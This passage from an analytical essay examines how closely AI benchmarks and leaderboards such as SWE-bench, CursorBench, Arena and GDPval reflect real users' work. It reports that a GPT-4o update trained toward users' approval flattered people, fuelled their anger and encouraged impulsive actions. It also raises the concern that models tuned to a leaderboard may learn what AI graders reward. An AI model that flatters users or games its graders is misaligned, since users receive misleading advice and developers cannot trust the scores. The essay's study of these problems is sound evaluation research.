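OpenAI had chosen items that a strong model repeatedly failed to solve, and unfair tests are a common reason for these failures. OpenAI also checked whether a test could reject a correct fix, while METR checked whether the test had rejected an acceptable patch. For example, a test might require a function name that the bug report never mentions. If a model then submitted a patch that wouldn't fix the bug under any name, OpenAI would count the item as flawed, but METR would find no wrongful rejection.

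The sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 19 per cent. Correcting for that case hardly changed METR's results, so wrongly rejected patches probably don't explain the gap it found. The same scoring rule accepts some bad repairs, as METR's study found, and rejects some good ones, as OpenAI's audit found.

### How developers word their requests

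A user whose program crashes on empty input may ask a coding agent to fix the crash without saying what the program should do instead. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared such requests with the problems in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. Removing requests that didn't ask for programming work left 718.

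A language model then labelled the information in each request. A bug report might describe the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the problem and the software environment. A feature request might describe the feature and explain why the user wants it. Any other information, such as a link, went into a separate category. In SWE-chat, 88 per cent of requests described only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with information from this last category. The same was true of only 7 per cent of the benchmark problems.

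Bare requests aren't always short. Those in SWE-chat averaged 1,427 characters, probably because users paste in code and error messages.

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the SWE-chat requests in content and style. The code, the original fix and the hidden tests stayed the same. Seven models then attempted both versions of each problem three times:

| Per cent solved | Original wording | Rewritten | Change on bug fixes | Change on features |
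|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

The average loss was 6.4 points: 9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on features. The only change in the ranking was MiMo V2.5 Pro's move from fourth place to second. Kim and colleagues report that it shifted by a statistically significant 3.7 points relative to Qwen, but the scores in the table give a shift of only 1.5. Since less than two points separated four of the models on the original problems, the change in ranking is weak evidence that a buyer relying on the benchmark would choose the wrong model.

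The best model's lead over the worst shrank from 19.8 points on the original wording to 15.8 on the rewritten requests, so about four fifths of it remained. This comparison between models can't show what happens when a developer trains one of them, but it suggests that most of a gain on the original wording would carry over for people who write less detailed requests.

The researchers tested which information mattered by removing one category at a time, using four of the models. Removing the desired behaviour from a bug report lowered scores by 8 points on average. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the other information together lowered them by less than 2. Removing the user's reason from a feature request lowered scores by about 3 points, though the effect was clear for only one model. Casual language made no consistent difference.

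The drop on bare requests may partly reflect unfair marking. If a user doesn't say what should happen on empty input, a model might return an empty result where the original fix displays an error message. The model would then fail the hidden test, though some users would be happy with either behavior. The drop still counts as part of the task gap under the definitions used here, because the scoring rule stayed the same. But the quality of the model's work may have fallen by less than 6.4 points.

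The drop may also be unusually large because Kim and colleagues could use only problems that originally contained every category of information, so there was more to remove. They didn't test the strongest models available, which might be better at guessing what users want. Since they changed only the wording, the 6.4-point drop doesn't include any loss from differences in projects, languages or kinds of work.

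*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2026) had earlier used patterns from developers' interactions to turn benchmark problems into requests like those of users. Kim and colleagues point out that it changed several properties of the text at once, so it is hard to tell which affected the scores. Their own experiment can separate the effects of missing information from those of casual language. Both projects give the model a single request to complete without further help.

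### When the model can ask

Real users can answer questions. In *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), each of the 500 Verified problems begins with a vague request, and the coding agent can message a user simulated by another language model. The simulated user is given the full bug report but not the solution or the tests.

Four models solved an average of 32.9 per cent of the problems with a standard scaffold and 44.1 per cent with one designed for interaction. King and Flanigan's own scaffold, in which the model is told to keep a list of missing details and ask about them, raised the average to 46.9 per cent. GPT-5 mini improved from 34.3 to 58.8 per cent and GPT-5 from 47.5 to 58.0, so GPT-5 lost the lead it had with the standard scaffold.

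Models can recover some missing information if their scaffold prompts them to ask for it. But a busy developer may be less willing to answer than a simulated one. The experiment also doesn't show how METR's models would have done with feedback, because the simulated user supplies details of the problem but can't review the code.

### The mix of work in different products

Developers also use coding agents for work that isn't in SWE-bench. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), who work at JetBrains, studied 4,782 sessions from people using the company's programming software. The sessions contain about 14,000 user messages. About half of the sessions have only one message, and a third have three or more. The researchers focused on this last third to learn how people interact with an agent over time.

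A language model sorted the messages into 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9 per cent and new features 18.9 per cent, so more than half were about something else. In the longer sessions, users asked how the project's own code worked in 6.1 per cent of messages and asked general programming questions in another 9.7 per cent. Users also asked the agent to plan changes, review or reorganize code, or run commands, and they often switched between kinds of work within a session.

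Slinko and colleagues used the same method on SWE-bench Pro and classified 54.7 per cent of its tasks as new features and 39.1 per cent as bug fixes. *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), however, counts all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro as bug fixes, along with all the tasks from four other benchmarks, although elsewhere it lists four types of task for SWE-bench Pro.

It is probably wrong to label every task a "bug fix". Of the 381 problems that Kim and colleagues took from Verified and Pro, 189 were feature requests. The JetBrains percentages aren't exact either, because the researchers had no human-labelled messages to check them against, and three language models agreed on only about 76 per cent of the labels in a sample. SWE-bench Pro covers about a quarter of what the JetBrains users asked for if it consists only of bug fixes, and about 45 per cent if it also includes features.

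A bug-fixing score can still indicate how well a model does other work. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 tasks of eight types, including writing tests, improving performance and explaining code. With one scaffold, the model that was better at fixing bugs also had the higher average score on the other seven types in 40 of the 45 possible pairs. Someone who chooses a model for other work by its bug-fixing score relies on this correlation, which may not hold once developers train specifically on fixing bugs.

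The Qwen model that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on artificial bugs scored 17.9 per cent on explaining code, while the other nine models scored between 29.2 and 56.8 per cent. The model that graded the explanations had instructions to give no credit for answers containing only code changes, which a model trained to write repairs might well produce. But the Qwen model was also one of the smaller models, so its training may not be the reason for its low score.

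### Which users the test should represent

Slinko and colleagues also classified 1,000 sessions from each of three public collections. SpecStory had the mix of work closest to JetBrains's, but with more planning. In DataClaw, users mostly sent short instructions to run something. In SWE-chat, the collection behind RealSWE, running commands and planning were the most common kinds of work. Depending on the collection, 52 to 70 per cent of sessions had at least three messages, compared with 33 per cent at JetBrains.

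Requests may differ as much in wording as in the mix of work. The first message of a JetBrains session averages about 31 words, which would be under 200 characters of ordinary text. Kim and colleagues report an average of 1,427 characters for SWE-chat. The two sets of requests were filtered differently, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but a test that matches SWE-chat's requests may be unrealistic for JetBrains users.

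Users of coding agents therefore don't all care about the same task, so anyone who claims that a benchmark tests the right task has to say which users it is right for. The argument that training toward a benchmark is harmless when its task is the goal can still apply, but only for users whose work resembles the benchmark.

An invented example shows how the choice of users can change which model is better. Model A completes 60 per cent of bug fixes and answers 70 per cent of questions about code correctly. Model B completes 50 per cent of bug fixes and answers 85 per cent of questions. If *w* is the share of bug fixes among a product's requests, and the rest are questions, their success rates are

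**A: 60w + 70(1 − w)**

**B: 50w + 85(1 − w)**

A does better than B only if *w* is above 0.6. At *w* = 0.3, A succeeds on 67 per cent of requests and B on 74.5 per cent. A company can calculate this for its own mix of work if a benchmark reports a separate score for each kind, but not from a single score for bug fixes.

How often users make a request also doesn't measure how valuable it is. Users may rarely ask an agent to delete files, but a mistake in doing so can be very harmful. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing such requests separately, because a benchmark that matched the usual mix of requests would include almost none of them. They also recommend recording when the mix was measured, since it changes as products and models do. Users of an agent that reviews code badly will probably stop asking it for reviews, so a test based on their later requests would miss work they might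 still want done.

To fit a benchmark to a particular mix, Slinko and colleagues compare it with the users' sessions in three respects: session length (*L*), types of request (*T*) and the order in which one type follows another (*R*). Each comparison gives a number from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for an exact match. The overall match is

**100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)**

SWE-bench Pro's match score is 0 because each of its tasks has one message, while the selected JetBrains sessions all have at least three. This is partly due to the selection, since half of all JetBrains sessions also have only one message. When the researchers split 700 of the tasks into three successive requests, the score rose to 59.6. Adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8.

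Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost of running the models but had no consistent effect on how many they solved. The models eventually received all the information in this test, whereas some of it was missing in RealSWE. Models therefore seem to cope better with late information than with missing information. The adapted benchmark still lacks many kinds of request, because it is unclear how a program could reliably grade a plan or a code review.

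### CursorBench

A company that sells a coding product can build a test from its own sessions. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built CursorBench this way. Cursor's software can trace finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it, which provides both a realistic request and a solution that a developer kept. The requests in CursorBench are deliberately short. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one consists of a pasted error report and the word "fix".

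Since a short request can have many good solutions, Cursor uses AI agents to grade the answers instead of relying only on fixed tests. Many of the tasks come from its private code, so the answers are less likely to be in models' training data, and Cursor replaces tasks every few months. It also compares CursorBench with measurements from live use, including experiments in which it changes the agent for some users. The live measurements can reveal changes that the grading agents score well but developers dislike. Jain reports that CursorBench's ranking of models matches the live measurements more closely than the rankings from public benchmarks do.

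CursorBench could therefore reduce all three gaps for Cursor. Private tasks make item fitting harder, real requests bring the test closer to its users' work, and flexible marking means a repair isn't rejected because of an unexpected function name. Cursor's leaderboard also shows what each model costs. On 1 December 2026, it listed Gemini 4 Neon at 65.4 per cent and about $11 a task, and Fable 5.2 at 61.3 per cent and about $48 a task, both at their highest settings.

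The test still doesn't fully match what users ask for. The sessions come from Cursor's own engineers, who may work differently from its customers. Cursor's list of changes shows that version 3.0 started with editing, reorganizing code and fixing bugs, and that questions about the code, planning and code review were added only in version 3.1. Drawing tasks from real sessions therefore didn't by itself ensure that the test covered the range of what people asked for. Each change of tasks also makes scores from different versions harder to compare, so a higher score on a new version may not mean a better model.

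Outsiders can't inspect CursorBench's tasks or check how accurately the agents grade them. Epoch AI includes CursorBench in its collection of benchmark results, but it takes the scores from Cursor's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent check.

This matters because Cursor also trains models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but pulled ahead on CursorBench. The training could be harmless if it made the model especially good at the work Cursor's users do, in the software they use. But the model may also have learned what the marking agents score highly, or Cursor may have chosen versions of it by their scores on the same tasks. A customer who sees only the leaderboard can't tell these explanations apart, though Cursor might be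 able to with fresh tasks and live measurements.

Cognition, which also sells coding agents, describes a test with similar aims in *Introducing FrontierCode*. The test's task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to infer what the project's maintainers want. The agent also receives the project's rules on style and testing, and the marking takes quality into account. If the marking agrees with maintainers' judgments, fewer patches that a maintainer would reject should get high marks.

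A company can let outsiders check some of this without publishing its current tasks. Slinko and colleagues suggest publishing the mix of requests that a test is meant to match, which reveals nothing about any one session. Cursor could also release the tasks it has replaced, at least those that contain no private code. Maintainers could then review the patches that its agents had marked as correct, as they did in METR's study.

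## Chat rankings by users' own votes

Cursor's customers have to trust its choice of tasks and the agents that grade the results. Arena, a public website that ranks chat models, lets its users choose the tasks and judge the answers. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena.

A visitor to Arena types any request and sees answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". She can continue the conversation before she votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site chooses the models and doesn't reveal their names until she has voted, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the formula used in chess. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes.

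This arrangement seems to meet the three conditions of the reply better than any exam could. People who want answers both make the requests and judge the responses. Developers cannot have trained on requests that users have not yet written. When critics complained that companies were tuning their models to the site, Arena's operators defended the practice on similar grounds. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

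### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's voters are volunteers. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls them "a large community of model enthusiasts" in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), is the most detailed outside study of the site and draws on records of 2 million contests between models. Singh, Nan and colleagues think software developers are overrepresented among the voters. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited requests to 12,000 characters, which ruled out much work on long documents.

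The mix of requests changes over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of requests in languages other than English grew from 24 to 44 per cent. Russian rose from 1 per cent to almost 16 by December 2024. Chinese reached 16 per cent in March 2024, when Arena introduced a separate ranking for it, and then fell back to 6. A model that is unusually good at Russian could have gained rating points over this period without changing.

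According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, about a third of requests counted as "hard" in November 2025 and 5.5 per cent as "expert". Arena also publishes separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, so a lawyer can look up the one closest to her work. The separate rankings are useful because win rates vary widely with the kind of request, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They also found that interested parties can shift vote-based rankings.

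Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from people who came to chat with a single model, by turning a tenth of these conversations into contests between two models. The requests tend to be longer and harder, with more programming, and probably resemble ordinary use more than requests people type to compare models. These votes also introduced new biases towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the voter had been talking to. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

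### Versions tested in private

Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of Arena requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Arena now limits how many times a very common request can count, which removes about 10 per cent of the votes.

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels, so they can also choose among versions of a model by their scores. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 such models from Meta, or 43 including those in Arena's ranking for models that handle images. Picking the top scorer favours lucky versions as well as good ones. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but they reported a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and one of about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile. Arena replied that any such figure depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the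 researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 51.6 per cent of contests.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the live site by submitting the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so Arena was right to call the difference noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That difference is slightly larger than chance would easily explain, so voters probably preferred one version.

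If a company picks a version that scored well by luck, its rating should fall as new votes come in after the release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such a score as "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. A benchmark with 500 fixed questions can't correct for luck in this way. If the company instead picks the version that voters actually prefer, its advantage lasts, and Arena argues that a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

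The remaining objection is about fairness between companies. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of versions a company may test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let any company test several versions if the site has capacity and receive the results privately. A company that tests one version therefore competes against the best of the many versions another company tested.

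### Training on Arena's conversations

Testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. Arena replied that open models took part in 40.9 per cent of contests. Adding fully open-source models brings the study's figure to 38.6 per cent, which is close to Arena's.

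To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Arena data in training, in per cent | Contests won on ArenaHard, in per cent | MMLU score, in per cent |
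|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent is worth about 200 points under the rating formula. Arena replied that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate 98.6 per cent with Arena's rankings. But that correlation comes from existing models, and it might not hold for models that have trained on this kind of data.

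Singh and colleagues went too far when they concluded, from the lack of improvement on MMLU, that the gains were highly specific to Arena and might be overfitting. They meant ArenaHard as a held-out test, so most of the gain was probably task fitting. MMLU's lettered questions are also a poor check on whether a model has improved at answering ordinary requests. A better check would be to give the three copies requests from a different chat service and let its users judge the answers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they disclose this.

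### The Llama 4 version that voters liked

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. Users soon noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena version, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

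Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the released model to the ranking. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Under the current rules, a company that wants to launch with a score from an early version must confirm in writing that this version is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it has retested it.

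The voting was fair. Visitors compared the experimental version with others on their own requests, without knowing its name, and preferred it. But its rating didn't show how good a different model was. The new rule deals with that problem, but it would still allow Meta to release the experimental version and keep the high rating. Whether that would give users a better product depends on why voters liked it.

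### Length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research organization that then ran the site, explains how it adjusts for this. Normally, the calculation predicts each vote only from the strengths of the two models. The adjusted version adds terms for differences in style:

**log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄**

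The four *z* values compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For length, *z* is proportional to the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, so 40 words against 20 gives a much larger *z* than 520 against 500. The calculation fits the strengths and the four weights (γ) to the votes jointly. A model that wins mainly because its answers are long gets a lower strength, since the length term accounts for many of its wins.

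Length had a weight of 0.249, and the other three had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If LMSYS scaled each *z* to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation beats an equally strong one 56 per cent of the time. That was enough to move some models by five places or more. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and the leader stayed first.

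LMSYS points out that the adjustment may take away credit a model deserved, because a longer answer may also be better, for example when it explains the reasoning step by step. Only an experiment that varies the length and keeps the content the same could separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. Arena publishes its text ranking both with and without the adjustment.

Arena later added emojis and emotional tone to the calculation, and the experimental Llama 4 dropped in the ranking. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 per cent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some people ask a model to make fun of them. Some of the advantage of tone may therefore come from doing what the user asked.

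An adjustment like this covers only the features that someone has thought to measure. Before Arena measured emojis, a developer who trained on votes could gain from emoji use even in the adjusted ranking. The same is true now of any other feature that pleases voters but isn't yet measured.

Voters may also miss factual errors, which are harder to see than a list or an emoji. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference votes do little to enforce correctness, and Arena's data gives this some support. In July 2026, Arena began checking the claims in answers against credible online sources. It found only a weak positive relation between a model's factual accuracy and its popularity with voters, calling the two "largely orthogonal". This is partly because a model makes no false claims when it declines to answer, but loses votes, so voters aren't necessarily indifferent to the truth. Still,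 the popularity ranking is a poor guide for someone who needs accurate answers. Arena also offers a ranking that combines votes with accuracy, but users have to switch it on (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026).

Voters can judge the results of some requests on the spot. A user who asks for a limerick knows whether she likes it, and one who asks for a short program can run it before she votes. For such requests, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is too sweeping when it concludes that preference rankings seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users.

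### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users can give any answer to their own requests a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives OpenAI a more direct measure of their approval than Arena does. A test based on these ratings would have hardly any gap between the task it tests and the task users want done.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In training the update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable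 answers.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reaction. It finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and users' feedback that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began fully restoring the old version.

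The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, so it does not isolate the effect of training toward approval. OpenAI also calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, users' approval and the company's own tests agreed, and both were misleading. Fresh requests from real users would not have exposed the fault, because it was in the scoring rule.

### Votes now and judgments later

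The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Suppose a man asks whether he should leave his job to open a restaurant. One answer contains praise for his courage, and the other contains a question about how many months of rent he can pay without customers. He may well vote for the first and regret a year later not reading the second more carefully. Someone who asks for medical advice may never find out which answer was better.

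There is still a good case for respecting the vote. The man knows more than any tester about what he wants from his life, and perhaps he had already done the sums and wanted encouragement. A developer that overrules him substitutes its own taste for his. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. A later judgment isn't always better either, since the restaurant may fail through bad luck after sound advice. For a joke or a birthday poem, the immediate reaction is most of what matters.

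These are reasons not to replace users' judgment with experts', but they are not reasons to avoid asking users again later. In an invented example, a new version wins 70 per cent of immediate votes against the old one, but when the same people look back a month later, only 48 per cent prefer its answers. Training toward immediate votes would have made the product slightly worse by the users' own standard. If the later figure were 65 per cent, most of the gain would be real. Neither Arena nor OpenAI has published such a comparison, so the size of this scoring gap is unknown.

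Rankings can also use what people do with an answer as evidence. Arena's ranking of agents, started in June 2026, takes into account whether users download the files an agent makes, ask it to try again or have to correct it. Downloading a file takes more commitment than clicking a vote button, but a user can still download a report full of mistakes.

Arena has also offered a ranking based on *reward models* since July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. These are programs that learn from millions of past votes to predict which answer people would prefer, so they can rank a new model without waiting for people to vote. But a program that learns from votes will probably also learn to favour length and cheerfulness where voters do, and it can't run the code or revise its prediction after a bad experience. A developer who trains toward this ranking optimizes for predicted first impressions,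 which are further from what users value than the votes themselves.

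## How often AI benchmarks sample the work they stand for

Arena gets its requests from the same people whose approval it measures, and new requests arrive every day. For most other AI benchmarks, researchers write or collect a fixed set of questions and grade the answers with an answer key or a program. Two surveys help show how many of these benchmarks contain anything like the work people want done.

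### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They started with 46,114 papers, searched the titles and abstracts for keywords, and had GPT-4o mini discard papers that didn't qualify. Twenty-nine experts then read the rest and answered the same questions about each benchmark.

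Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks tested models on complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that answers a question in ordinary English. About a third used partly real tasks. For example, WebShop takes shopping requests from real people but sends the model to a mock website. Other benchmarks used exam questions, or invented situations such as a conversation followed by questions about what each speaker believes.

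Researchers often took their items from whatever was available. The review found that 42.6 per cent of benchmarks reused items from earlier ones and 31.2 per cent used items generated by a language model. Only 17.1 per cent drew any items at random from a defined population. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

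Even random sampling helps only if the questions are drawn from the work the benchmark stands for. A random sample of old exam questions fairly represents old exams, but users may never ask questions like those.

Exact matching with an expected answer supplied at least part of the score in 81.3 per cent of benchmarks, and human ratings did in 13.0 per cent. Exact matching can come close to measuring what a user wants from a word problem, but it can't measure whether a client would accept a report.

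Of the papers, 53.4 per cent gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and 31.2 per cent compared it with a more realistic setting. These figures don't measure how many benchmarks are good samples, because a benchmark may be a good sample even if nobody has argued that it is.

The experts' answers involved a good deal of judgment. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, such as CursorBench, and counts every benchmark once, whether or not any developer trains toward it. The reply about harmless training depends only on whether the few benchmarks that developers compete on are good samples, and the review gives no separate figure for those.

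### Agent benchmarks and people's jobs

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared the tasks in 43 agent benchmarks with O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Agents are models that act step by step in a web browser or other software. To save money, the researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks, and GPT-5 matched 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks to kinds of work in O\*NET.

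The tasks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6 per cent of US workers. Other fields received very few, even though most of their work takes place on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital, in per cent | Share of benchmark tasks, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88 | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71 | 0.7 |
| Law | 70 | 0.3 |

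Wang and colleagues think convenience explains this better than economic importance does. Benchmark builders prefer work with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Few benchmark tasks involved dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

By the study's percentages, OpenAI's GDPval covers 11 of O\*NET's 23 job families, SWE-bench covers 3, and all 43 benchmarks together cover 13. These figures are generous, since a single task about a contract would count law as covered. Wang and colleagues point out that a task can be relevant to a job without representing its scope or complexity. Of the tasks they labelled, 27 per cent needed only one skill.

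Two people checked GPT-5's labels on 90 tasks, and agreement was about 90 per cent. That is good enough for a skew this large, though 90 tasks across 43 benchmarks are too few to show much about any one benchmark.

The number of people in an occupation is also a rough guide to what they want from AI, and records of use are a better one. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT conversations found that most messages had nothing to do with paid work and that few were about programming. Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task, has found that programming is the most common use. A collection of benchmarks dominated by programming therefore matches what ChatGPT's users do much less closely than what Claude's users do.

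But records of use leave out work that people would hand over if the models were better at it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built their benchmark, *GDPval*, from jobs instead. They call records of use lagging indicators, because people can take years or decades to adopt a new technology.

### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations that consist mainly of computer work and whose workers together earn the most. The 44 chosen occupations include film editors, social workers and estate agents.

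OpenAI then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each wrote a request, often with files attached, and supplied a finished piece of work, both based on what they had produced in their jobs. Other experts reviewed each task about five times and, on average, rated it 4.4 out of 5 for how representative it was. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

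Using the same number of tasks for every occupation makes it easy to report results for each one, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of work in the economy. The experts also chose which parts of their jobs to turn into tasks. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as devised by experts, which makes them somewhat less realistic than actual commissions.

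An expert from the same occupation marks the answers by reading the request and ranking two or more pieces of work without knowing who or what produced them. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work at least as good as the professional's. The experts may sometimes have guessed the source, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with each other on 71 per cent of comparisons.

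Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original study, at 47.6 per cent. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent by February 2026 (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties). Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September. But its version of the test has an AI judge compare models with each other and includes no human work, so it can't measure how often Astra matches a professional.

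A win rate also differs from the share of work that a client could use. OpenAI asked more experts to look at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 29 per cent of ratings, they judged it unfit for use, including 3 per cent in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a dangerously wrong diagnosis. In another 23 per cent they judged the model's work better after all, and in most of the rest they judged it acceptable but weaker. In OpenAI's cost calculations, GPT-5 has a win rate of 39 per cent. If it lost the other 61 per cent, about 18 per cent of all its work was unfit for use and about 2 per cent was catastrophic. A client who only needs acceptable work could therefore use far more than the 39 per cent that won, but a hospital might care most about the 2 per cent that was catastrophic.

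One of OpenAI's experiments is an example of harmless optimization toward a test. GPT-5 lost many comparisons because of formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a prompt that told it to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 per cent, and the win rate rose by 5 points. The prompt doesn't refer to any particular task, and anyone who needs a readable PDF benefits from it.

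GDPval's requests are unusually complete. They state what the client wants, which files matter and how the result should look, details an employee often has to find out. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. RealSWE also found that performance fell when bug reports gave less detail.

Each request also gets only one response, with no questions or revisions. OpenAI left out work that depends on personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that professionals delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, not that AI can take over whole jobs.

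### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) draws most of its projects from work that freelancers had already completed. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, advertised on the freelance website Upwork and bought samples of past projects for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished product. The benchmark has 240 projects, including 3D models, animated advertisements and floor plans. Most came through Upwork, and the researchers found or commissioned the others.

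The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were only 11.5 hours and $200. The average time is close to that of a random sample of Upwork jobs, so the projects seem about as large as ordinary freelance work.

The kinds of work are less representative. The researchers excluded 21 of Upwork's 64 categories, for example because the work was physical or evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser. The browser requirement ruled out back-end programming. They also excluded projects that required talking with the client or working in a team. The final set covers 23 categories and leans toward design, video and other visual work. The freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and they may have preferred tidy ones.

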